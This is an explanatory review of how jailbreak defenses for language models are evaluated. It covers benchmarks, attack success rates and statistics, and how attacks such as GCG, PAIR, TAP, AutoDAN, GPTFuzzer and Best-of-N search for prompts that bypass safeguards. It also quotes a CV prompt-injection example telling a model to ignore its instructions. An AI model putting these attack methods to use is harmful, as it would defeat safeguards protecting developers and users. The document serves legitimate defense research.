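# What a fixed automated jailbreaking attacker can and cannot tell us about defense strength

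## Jailbreaks, defenses and the standard test

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware. An attacker can try to get around this by putting the request in a fictional scene, encoding it, translating it into a rarer language, or attaching a string of apparent gibberish that a search program has found to work. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which they usually test by running a few attack algorithms from earlier papers at their default settings against the defended model and reporting the percentage of harmful requests that got through. A low percentage alone doesn't show whether the defense is strong, the attack was weak, or the attack was poorly suited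 to that particular defense.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and writes to the model directly. In a prompt injection, untrusted text, often in data the model reads while doing its job, overrides the instructions that an application or its user gave the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

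Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, point out that a jailbreak is defined by its goal, getting content the model learned to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding a trusted instruction. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because nothing in the model's safety training forbids it. A role-play trick sent to a model with no application around it is a jailbreak but not an injection. The injured party usually differs too, since a jailbreaker works against the wishes of the model's developer, whereas an injection typically harms the system's own user, for example by sending that user's private data to a stranger.

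Jailbreaking and prompt injection pose nearly the same measurement problem. Damianakis and Psounis describe the injection attacker's task as a search through all the text the attacker could insert for the string most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's goal. The jailbreaker's task has the same form. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are about 10<sup>250</sup> strings of 50 tokens, so no test can try them all, and every test result shows only what one particular search found. Much of the best evidence about weak searches also comes from work on prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses, most of which guard against prompt injection. Injection tests can also be easier to score, because some check for a plain event, such as whether the model printed a set phrase, while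 a jailbreak test requires a judgment about whether a passage is harmful.

### Four kinds of defense

Nasr and colleagues sort defenses by how they work. Prompting defenses add instructions to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Training defenses change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it to resist example attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that inspect the input or output and replace anything they flag with a stock refusal. Secret checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. In one design, a detector model must repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and failure to repeat the key suggests that the text contained instructions.

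Because some defenses are built into the model and others sit around it, the target of a test is the model together with any surrounding defense. The target also includes settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary between attempts. A result for a filter around one model may not hold for the same filter around another.

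### What the attacker may do

A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it can access and what resources it has. The most common way to classify threat models is by access. A white-box attacker can read the target's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide this case further, because some services reveal the probability of each possible next token while others return only text. NIST adds a gray-box category for access between white-box and black-box.

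A transfer attack combines white-box and black-box access. For example, a researcher may compute an attack string on an open model, with full access to its weights, and then send the string to a closed commercial model, whose weights the researcher cannot see.

### The test, step by step

The tester first chooses behaviors, which are harmful requests that the attacker tries to get fulfilled. Most papers draw theirs from a public collection, and two collections from 2024 became the usual sources. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 behaviors, 400 with text alone and 110 with an image, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. It was published with 18 attack methods and results for 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 behaviors based on OpenAI's usage policies. About half are new, and the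 rest come from earlier sets, including HarmBench. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity for personal gain is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Testers can use the harmless requests to detect a defense that scores well by refusing everything related to a sensitive subject.

Next the tester runs an attack algorithm, which turns each behavior into one or more prompts, and sends the prompts to the target. Each response the target generates during the attack counts as one target call. Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on how many tokens the target may generate could change the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, and that this limit varied between earlier papers. They fixed it at 512 tokens.

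A judge then decides whether each response counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge can be a person, but Mu (2026) observes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that expert reading is too expensive when a study produces thousands of responses, so the judge is normally another model, which makes errors of its own. The verdict also depends on how success is defined. HarmBench's criteria count a response if the model clearly tried to do what the behavior describes, even if the resulting code would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence, so a "successful" jailbreak may not have given anyone a working tool.

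What remains is arithmetic. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of behaviors for which the attacker obtained a response judged harmful, within a stated budget. For a set *D* of behaviors and *N* attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\; \max_{1 \le n \le N} J(R_{d,n},\, d)$$

where $R_{d,n}$ is the target's response to the *n*-th attempt at behavior *d*, and the judge *J* returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success in *N* attempts is enough for the behavior to count.

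Suppose a tester takes 100 behaviors and allows ten attempts at each, for 1,000 target calls in all. Without the defense, the attack obtains at least one harmful response for 70 behaviors, so the undefended baseline attack success rate (ASR) is 70%. With the defense on, the judge marks 20 of the 1,000 responses as harmful, and these belong to 8 behaviors. The ASR is now 8%, a relative reduction of about 89%. Some papers instead use ASR for the share of individual attempts that worked, which here is 2%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a count of attacks, when the usual quantity is a count of goals met.

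The baseline shows whether an attack works at all. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a recent and careful example of the standard test, ran 19 published attacks on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors and scored the responses with HarmBench's judge. Three of the attacks were once-famous prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Against GPT-4o with no added defense, and with five attempts per behavior, all three scored 0%, while asking directly for the harmful content scored 7%. Even a defense that did nothing would have had a perfect result against those three prompts, so Luo and Han dropped them before testing their 15 defenses. Readers can't detect this problem in a paper that omits the baseline.

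### Static, fixed and defense-aware attacks

The same five steps can accommodate very different attackers, and the difference lies in what the tester settled before looking at the defense.

In the simplest version, the tester replays a static attack set, a list of existing attack prompts sent unchanged. People may have written the prompts, or an algorithm may have generated them earlier against another target. Chao and colleagues tested defenses this way in JailbreakBench's first set of results. They took the prompts that each attack had found against an undefended model and sent them to the same model with a defense added. An attack called GCG, which appends a computed suffix to the request, had succeeded on 80% of behaviors against the open model Vicuna. With a filter that blocks text too improbable to be ordinary language, the old suffixes succeeded on 3%. Prompts from PAIR, an attack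 that produces fluent English, succeeded on 69% with and without the filter. Chao and colleagues called this "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and noted that replayed prompts give only a lower bound on what a worst-case attacker could achieve.

A fixed attacker is an attack algorithm that runs afresh against the defended target, with a method and settings chosen without regard to the defense. Many such algorithms adapt their prompts to the target's replies. In PAIR, for example, one language model writes a prompt, then revises it based on the target's reply. JailbreakBench's default configuration runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel, each for up to three rounds. The final prompts may look nothing like the first ones, but PAIR run this way is still a fixed attacker because nobody changed its instructions, scoring or number of rounds in response to the defense. If a filter answers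 every flagged prompt with the same stock refusal, PAIR keeps rewriting by the same rules, whether or not they work against a filter.

In a defense-aware attack, a person, or a program acting for one, has considered how the defense works and changed the attack's objective, method or settings to counter it. Against a filter, for example, the attacker might reward prompts that the filter is less likely to flag, as well as prompts that draw out a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of this kind in their re-test and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of the 12 defenses, the majority of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

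The literature usually calls these attacks adaptive, but the word also describes algorithms that merely react to the target's replies. NIST applies it to Crescendo, an attack that leads the target toward a forbidden subject over several turns. One of the 19 attacks in Luo and Han's study is named Adaptive, but their test uses prompts prepared on a different model and the same budget against every defense. A paper can therefore truthfully report that its defense withstood an adaptive attack even if nobody adapted an attack to that defense.

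### Why authors use published algorithms

Running a published attack unchanged, at its default settings, makes results comparable across papers and lets other groups repeat the test. Before the shared benchmarks existed, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in the literature on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods.

Using a fixed automated attacker also saves labor, and the savings are growing. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper and writes a working version of its attack, in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions had nearly the same average success rate as the originals, although the rates for individual attacks differed by 5.7 percentage points on average. Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 against ten models, keeping the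 default settings even for attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target. The approach saves human effort more than computing, since GCG took about 20 minutes on a data-center graphics chip to produce a single prompt for a small model when Mazeika and colleagues ran it.

When every author tailors the attack to the defense being tested, the resulting success rates are no longer measured the same way, so they are harder to compare. Chao and colleagues recognized this conflict and favored tailoring. Their benchmark, JailbreakBench, standardizes the behaviors, the judge and the implementations of defenses, but deliberately leaves attacks open because they expected a proper attack to differ from one defense to the next. Researchers still got into the habit of running the stock attacks at their default settings.

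### What a low rate licenses

Chouldechova and colleagues compare interpreting an attack success rate (ASR) to interpreting a clinical trial. If 65% of the treated patients survived for three years, that figure describes only those patients. Inferring that future patients will do as well requires an argument that they resemble the patients in the trial, and calling the treatment better requires a further judgment about what should count as better. Similarly, a low ASR describes the result of one attack, at one budget, on one list of behaviors, as scored by one judge. The conclusion that a defense is strong covers every attacker the threat model admits, most of whom have not yet tried to break it. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

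JailbreakBench's results show that a model can resist several attacks and still be vulnerable to another. Against Llama 2, an open model from Meta with no extra defense, an attack that combined a hand-tuned prompt template with random search succeeded on 90% of behaviors. In the same comparison, PAIR and a popular handwritten prompt each succeeded on 0%, and GCG succeeded on 3%. A reader who saw only those three figures could reasonably have called the model close to immune. When a paper reports that a fixed attacker succeeded on 3% of behaviors, that figure alone doesn't show how much is due to the defense and how much to the attacker.

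## How the common attack algorithms search for a jailbreak

No attacker can try every possible prompt, so an attack algorithm is a rule for choosing which few to try. Nasr and colleagues describe most of these algorithms as a loop that proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the best, and updates how it proposes the next batch. Attacks differ mainly in where the candidates come from and what the score measures. A search can't find a prompt that its proposal step never produces, and it discards a promising prompt that scores badly.

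The score is usually a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is a harmful answer. Early in a search nearly every answer is a refusal, and labeling them all "failed" doesn't show which came closest to succeeding. Many designers therefore use a more graded score, such as the probability that the model starts to agree, or a rating from another model.

### GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request as written and added a 20-token suffix. The algorithm changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, starting with "Sure, here is". A model that starts this way usually goes on to supply the harmful content. Zou and colleagues didn't target a complete harmful answer, because a request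 has many acceptable answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would be useless for other requests. They also avoided targeting only the first word, since a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

The quantity that GCG minimizes is called the token-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\right)$$

Here *x* is the full input including the suffix, and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>H</sub> are the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the opening, about 0.7 if the chance is 50%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

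At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement token would lower the loss at each of the 20 positions. It shortlists the best 256 replacements per position, giving 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. The original setting repeats this for 500 steps, so one run evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates. In these evaluations, the model only computes the probability of a fixed phrase and doesn't write a response, so they don't count as target calls.

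GCG's loss doesn't reward readable text, so its suffixes come out as gibberish. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of attack prompts, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. GCG's prompts against the open model Vicuna averaged 1,532, compared with 23 for a well-known hand-written jailbreak. GCG therefore almost never tests how the target model handles fluent prompts. Because the loss targets a particular opening to the model's answer, GCG also passes over any prompt that would draw out a harmful answer with a different opening, and a model may produce the target opening and then refuse anyway.

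When an attacker uses GCG for a transfer attack, running it longer can lower the success rate. Zou and colleagues found that transfer success rose during the first half of a run and then declined as the suffix became specialized to the models used to compute it, while the loss on those models kept falling.

### PAIR and TAP

PAIR needs only the target's text replies. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) give an attacker model the behavior to elicit and instruct it to use role-play, a logical appeal or an appeal to authority. After each failure, the attacker model receives its prompt, the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and writes down what to improve before it revises the prompt.

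By default, PAIR runs 30 parallel streams of three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 calls to the target and revises each prompt at most twice. Most of the effort therefore goes into fresh starts, but these don't vary much. Of the 88 jailbreaks that Chao and colleagues found for Vicuna, 82 came from the role-play instructions. A defense that recognized role-play and little else could look strong against PAIR.

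Results also depend on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviors with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and on 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training interfered and it had trouble producing the required output format.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR. In the version that *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) tested, the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model deletes those that have drifted off topic before they use up a target call. The target answers the rest, the evaluator rates the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-rated prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no deletions.

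On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 calls to the target model, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed TAP's branching, its success rate fell to 48%. When they kept the branching but stopped deleting off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72% and the average number of calls rose to 55.4.

Both attacks need replies that differ from one another. If the target answers everything with the same refusal, TAP's candidates all get the same rating, and the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks under a shared limit, which was 100 target calls per behavior for most of them. TAP succeeded on 91.5% of behaviors against Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 58% and 22.5% against two open gpt-oss models from OpenAI. *Fair ASR* suggests that the gpt-oss models'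 highly uniform refusals may have hampered a different attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, which also learns from replies. The same could be true of TAP, though the paper didn't test this.

PAIR and TAP also never produce gibberish like GCG's. When Mehrotra and colleagues compared the three on Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests, TAP on 4% and GCG on 54%. The size of that gap is uncertain because GCG's results on this model vary widely between papers. Chao and colleagues measured 2% for GCG, using different requests and a different judge.

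### AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both start from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. AutoDAN takes one such prompt and has a language model reword it many times. Each version's score is GCG's token-forcing loss, so the attacker needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. The top 10% go into the next round unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the algorithm samples prompts with a preference for better scores, swaps sentences between pairs, and occasionally has the language model reword one. It also scores individual words by the scores of the prompts they appear in and replaces some words with better-scoring synonyms. The run ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A run took about 12 minutes per prompt on a data-center graphics chip.

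AutoDAN's prompts, like PAIR's, are fluent enough to get past a filter that blocks improbable text. In Liu and colleagues' test, AutoDAN's success rate against Vicuna was 98% with such a filter in place.

The search's success depends heavily on the starting prompt. On Llama 2, a basic version of the genetic search succeeded on 27% of requests when it began from a plain instruction to answer everything, and on 42% when it began from the hand-written jailbreak. That jailbreak alone succeeded on 2%, and the full algorithm reached 61%. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the variants close to the starting prompt, so the search can't find a jailbreak based on a different idea.

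*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash. The algorithm starts with a pool of hand-written templates, each with a slot for the harmful request. It picks a template, alters it, inserts the request and sends the result to the target. It adds the altered template to the pool if the judge reports a success and discards it otherwise. The algorithm therefore treats a template that almost worked the same as a useless one, and the pool never grows if the target blocks every attempt.

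A simple rule for choosing templates that favors past successes can keep returning to descendants of the first template that worked. Yu and colleagues designed GPTFuzzer's tree search to spread the attempts more widely, but all the candidates still descend from the original collection. In He and colleagues' test, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 78.5% of behaviors against Llama 3.1 8B and on 15% against GPT-4o.

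### Best-of-N and hand-written templates

Best-of-N has no update step. The attacker makes random changes to the characters of a request, sends the result, and repeats until one attempt succeeds or *N* attempts have failed. This requires no attacker model and no knowledge of the target's internals. The original paper fitted a power law to how success grows with *N*, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects it.

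Many of Best-of-N's successes are partly luck. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had worked, 100 times each at a sampling temperature of 1. On average, the prompts produced a harmful response only 30% of the time. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliably harmful patterns. *N* draws amount to *N* attempts only if they differ. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the difference has to come from randomness in how the attacker encodes the request, in the target, or in the target's defense. Best-of-N changes the surface of a request but never its framing or argument. Even so, its success rate averaged 81.3% across five models in He and colleagues' test, higher than six of the seven attacks that used an attacker model.

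Attacks that use hand-written templates have no loop. The attacker inserts the request into each template on a list and stops when the list runs out, so a larger budget doesn't help. Results depend heavily on whether the target is vulnerable to the trick the templates use. He and colleagues tested eight templates from CodeAttack, which nests the request in program code, and at least one of them worked on an average of 90.7% of behaviors. Eight templates from another set, DeepInception, averaged 24.1%, ranging from 56.5% on Llama 3.1 8B to 0% on one of the gpt-oss models.

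As usually run, these attacks send the target each prompt as a separate conversation. PAIR's attacker model keeps earlier rounds in its context, but the target receives only the current prompt. Yu and colleagues converted the multi-turn jailbreaks they collected into single messages. These searches therefore do not cover multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo.

### Why text is harder to search than images

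Researchers adopted the practice of testing defenses with automated attacks from image recognition, where an attacker changes pixel values slightly so that a model mislabels the picture. The gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and a small enough change has roughly the predicted effect, an algorithm can make steady progress in many small steps. Nasr and colleagues note that such algorithms needed little compute and broke image defenses far more effectively than any person could. They find that automated attacks on language models, by contrast, are slow, need a lot of compute and are sensitive to their settings, and that expert humans routinely outperform them.

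Text doesn't allow small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of switching to a different token, so GCG has to run the model on each of its 512 candidates. A small change in wording can also shift the model's behavior abruptly. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Even at the low end, a 20-token suffix has about 600,000 possible single-token changes, and GCG evaluates fewer than 0.1% of them at each step.

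Methods closer to the image attacks did badly. Zou and colleagues tested two, PEZ and GBDA, which optimize continuous quantities instead of tokens and then convert the result into text. On Vicuna, PEZ succeeded on 11% of behaviors and GBDA on 4%, compared with 99% for GCG.

Small details of a search can matter as much as the general approach. AutoPrompt, an older algorithm, is nearly identical to GCG, but at each step it picks one position in the suffix before looking for replacements, while GCG considers all positions. Zou and colleagues used each algorithm to search for a single suffix for 25 behaviors on Llama 2, evaluating the same number of candidates per step. AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 36% of the behaviors and GCG's on 88%. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have greatly overestimated how well the model resisted such suffixes.

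### What default settings cost the attacker

An algorithm's default settings reflect the models its designers worked with, which were usually undefended. Chao and colleagues chose PAIR's 30 short streams after experiments on Vicuna, where most successes came in the first or second round. Streams of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. A defended target might require a different number or length of streams, or different instructions to the attacker model. Removing the sample prompts from those instructions lowered PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 93% to 76%. PAIR succeeded at most 4% of the time on Llama 2 and Claude, and Chao and colleagues wrote that these models might require changes to its prompt templates or settings.

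Jain and colleagues kept GCG's default hyperparameters when they tested defenses in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a much smaller search under the same name to compare how much computation different attacks use. They gave GCG 128 candidates per step for at most ten steps, or at most 1,280 evaluations, which is 1/200 of the original number. This version of GCG succeeded on 36% of behaviors against the open model Qwen3-4B, while PAIR succeeded on 98%. The smaller search suited that comparison, but a reader who saw only the name "GCG" could mistake the 36% for the original attack's result.

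Adjusting an attack can make it much stronger without any new principle. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to rework 33 published GCG-type attacks, with an open safety classifier from OpenAI as the target. With the same computing budget, the best published attack succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen, and the best reworked attack succeeded on 80%. Across the study, most progress came from recombining parts of existing attacks and changing their settings.

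Tuning an attack can overfit it to the phrases used for tuning. In a separate experiment in *Claudini*, a standard program for optimizing hyperparameters kept lowering the loss on those phrases while the loss on new phrases stopped improving. A tester who tunes an attack therefore needs to check it on behaviors not used for tuning.

The costs below are per behavior, at the settings described above.

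| Family | Access needed | Feedback used | Typical cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Probability of an agreeing opening | 256,000 loss evaluations | Fluent prompts; harmful answers that open differently |
| PAIR | Text replies | Replies and a yes/no verdict | Up to 90 target calls | Gibberish; ideas outside its three approaches |
| TAP | Text replies | Replies and a 1–10 rating | 12 to 116 target calls on average, depending on the model | Gibberish; little guidance when refusals are identical |
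| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | Probability of an agreeing opening | Up to 100 rounds, about 12 minutes on one chip | Prompts unlike its starting prompt |
| GPTFuzzer | Text replies | Yes/no verdict | One target call per altered template, up to a set limit | Ideas missing from the original templates |
| Best-of-N | Text replies | Yes/no verdict, used only to stop | Up to *N* target calls | New framings or arguments |
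| Hand-written templates | Text replies | None | One target call per template | Anything not on the list |

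## What an attack success rate from one attacker measures

Each blind spot in the table above is a set of prompts that a real attacker could send and the algorithm never tries. A defense has to withstand those prompts too. Its vulnerability under a threat model is the success rate of the best attacker that the threat model permits:

$$V = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \alpha_a \;\ge\; \alpha_{\text{tested}}$$

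Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted attackers, $\alpha_a$ is the true success rate of attacker *a*, and $\alpha_{\text{tested}}$ is the true success rate of the one attacker in the test. The best attacker does at least as well as any other, so one attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the vulnerability. If PAIR succeeds on 8% of behaviors, the vulnerability could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

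Adding attackers can raise the bound but never reduce it. Suppose one algorithm breaks 40 of 100 behaviors and another breaks 30, with 10 in common. An attacker who can run both breaks 60 behaviors, so the vulnerability is at least 60%.

Defense papers usually report how much a defense reduces an attack's success rate. The rates with and without the defense are both lower bounds on the best attacker's success rate. When the attack's rate falls from 70% to 8%, the best attacker's rate may have fallen only from 95% to 90%. The 62-point drop measures only how much the defense hindered that particular attack.

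### Successes and failures as evidence

One confirmed success refutes the claim that a target never produces a certain kind of output, and a high success rate refutes the claim that attackers rarely succeed. Any attack method counts, provided the threat model allows it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, often want only an "existence proof" that an attack can succeed, rather than a success rate.

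A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, and its weight depends on how likely the attack was to break a weak defense. Suppose a reader initially thinks a defense is equally likely to be strong or weak, and assumes that no attack breaks a strong one. If the attack breaks 90% of weak defenses, its failure raises the probability that this defense is strong from 50% to 91%. If it breaks only 20%, its failure raises the probability to 56%.

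If an attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure provides no evidence about the defense. Even if it succeeds there, a weak defense may happen to block the one thing the attack relies on, as the filter for improbable text did with GCG's suffixes. An attack tuned to the defended target is more likely to find any weakness, so its failure is stronger evidence that the defense works.

An attack may also fail because of the tester's own code. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six setups a researcher might reasonably choose. They varied the system message, the template that separates the user's text from the model's, the filter for unusable tokens, and the numerical precision. GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% in the five setups with a system message and was 47% in the one without. On Llama 2, mishandling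 a whitespace token, which is often invisible in printed text, lowered the success rate by 28%.

Papers also leave out details that an attack needs. When Fang and colleagues had their AI agents rebuild five attacks from the papers alone, the attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average. When the agents could also read the original code, the average was 86.3%, and one attack's success rate rose by 48.6 percentage points. Two testers who report using the same attack may therefore have run versions of very different strength.

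### What a confidence interval covers

Statistics can show how much a result might owe to the choice of behaviors. Suppose an attacker succeeds on none of 100 behaviors. If its true success rate on behaviors of this kind were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The 95% upper limit on the attacker's success rate is therefore about 3%. With 40 behaviors, the smallest number Beyer and colleagues found in their survey of recent papers, the limit is about 7%. The uncertainty is larger for rates near 50%. They calculate that 75 successes on 150 behaviors give a 95% interval from 42% to 58%, so a defense might have had no effect even if an attack's measured success rate fell from 55% to 45% on a list of that size.

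These calculations treat the behaviors as a random sample of the requests that matter. Researchers write or select the behaviors by hand, and Beyer and colleagues warn that real requests may not resemble them. The calculations also hold the attacker fixed. The 3% limit applies to the same algorithm, with the same settings, on similar behaviors. Testing 10,000 behaviors instead of 100 would lower the limit to 0.03% without adding any information about a different attacker.

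He and colleagues measured very different success rates for two attacks on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Rainbow Teaming, which uses a language model to evolve a varied collection of prompts, succeeded on none of 200 behaviors (95% upper limit 1.5%). ReNeLLM, which has a language model reword the request and then nests it in a scenario, succeeded on 97% of the same behaviors. Each attack could call the target up to 100 times per behavior, and ReNeLLM used only 7.1 calls on average.

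Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 96% and 98% of behaviors against two Llama 3.1 models and on 72.5% against the smaller gpt-oss model. A tester who had first tried the attack on those three models would have had good reason to trust it, and would still have concluded that gpt-oss-120b was nearly immune.

### How far attackers disagree

Fang and colleagues show more fully how success rates vary between attacks, because they tested 30 attacks on ten models using the same behaviors and the same judge. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the success rates ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. Six attacks scored 0%, including TAP, which had worked well against the older GPT-4 Turbo. JAIL-CON-CIT, the attack that reached 94%, disguises the request and samples several versions of it.

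The spread was more lopsided on gpt-oss-120b. Half of the attacks scored 0%, and only five reached 20%, but one of those five, Mousetrap, scored 82%. Mousetrap gives the model a disguised request along with the steps for reconstructing it. A tester who picked three of the 30 attacks at random would have a 90% chance of missing Mousetrap and a 57% chance of seeing only success rates below 20%.

The average success rate of all 30 attacks on gpt-oss-120b was 9%. This is the rate to expect from an attacker who chooses a method at random and never learns which ones work. Someone who can read the results, or try several methods, would choose Mousetrap. An average over a suite of attacks is therefore a poor measure of vulnerability, and adding more weak attacks to the suite would make the model look safer.

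No attack in the comparison was strongest on every target, so a tester can't just find the best one and use it on all of them. JAIL-CON-CIT, the most successful attack on GPT-5.1, scored 0% on gpt-oss-120b. The best type of attack also changed with the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts after reading the target's replies averaged 71.5%, compared with 45% for attacks that sample many candidates. On GPT-5.1, the sampling attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8%.

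Changing the attacker can even reverse a comparison between two targets. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-4B and a version with additional safety training. Luo and Han tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 with two attacks, Adaptive and DSN, that use prompts prepared with a surrogate model.

| Targets compared | Attack | Success on the first | Success on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version | GCG, ten steps | 36% | 67% |
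| Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version | PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version | Hand-written templates | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Adaptive | 2% | 100% |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | DSN | 97% | 30% |

Safety training made Qwen3-4B almost twice as vulnerable to GCG but considerably less vulnerable to PAIR, and it hardly changed the results for the templates. Chance doesn't explain why the GCG and PAIR results differ, since Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each test with ten random seeds and the 95% intervals extend at most two points either way. The difference might come from GCG's shortened search, which ran for only ten steps instead of the usual 500. The GCG row therefore shows how easily a very short search broke each model, and a full run might rank the models differently.

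Each attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, so the models are probably best compared by their highest rates, which are 98% for the original (from PAIR) and 83% for the safety-trained version. The gap is mild evidence that the training helped, but an untested attack could still reach 98% on the safety-trained model.

In Luo and Han's test, a baseline of plain requests would have exposed one of the misleading results. Plain requests, repeated as often as the attack's own prompts, succeeded on 7% of behaviors against Llama 2, while Adaptive succeeded on 2%. Because Adaptive did worse than plain requests, its low rate isn't evidence that Llama 2 resists jailbreaks. DSN's 30% against Llama 3 would have been harder to recognize as misleading, since it was above the 22% for plain requests, and only the comparison with Adaptive shows how much DSN missed.

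### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when anyone can meaningfully compare two attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability, and define that quantity by four choices:

- **Success criteria:** which responses count as successes, as an ideal adjudicator would decide. The judge in a test only approximates this adjudicator.
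- **Distribution of goals:** the whole population of harmful requests that the tester cares about. The behaviors in the test are a sample from it.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, and how it constructs its prompts.
- **Aggregation:** how the results of individual attempts combine into a verdict on each goal. For example, a goal may count if any of 50 attempts succeeds, or only if a single attempt does.

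A comparison of two attack success rates has to meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities the rates estimate are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this requirement no matter how many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately estimates its quantity.

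Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. On a Llama 2 model, the comparison reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model selected the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so selecting from 392 responses instead of using one could account for much of the gap.

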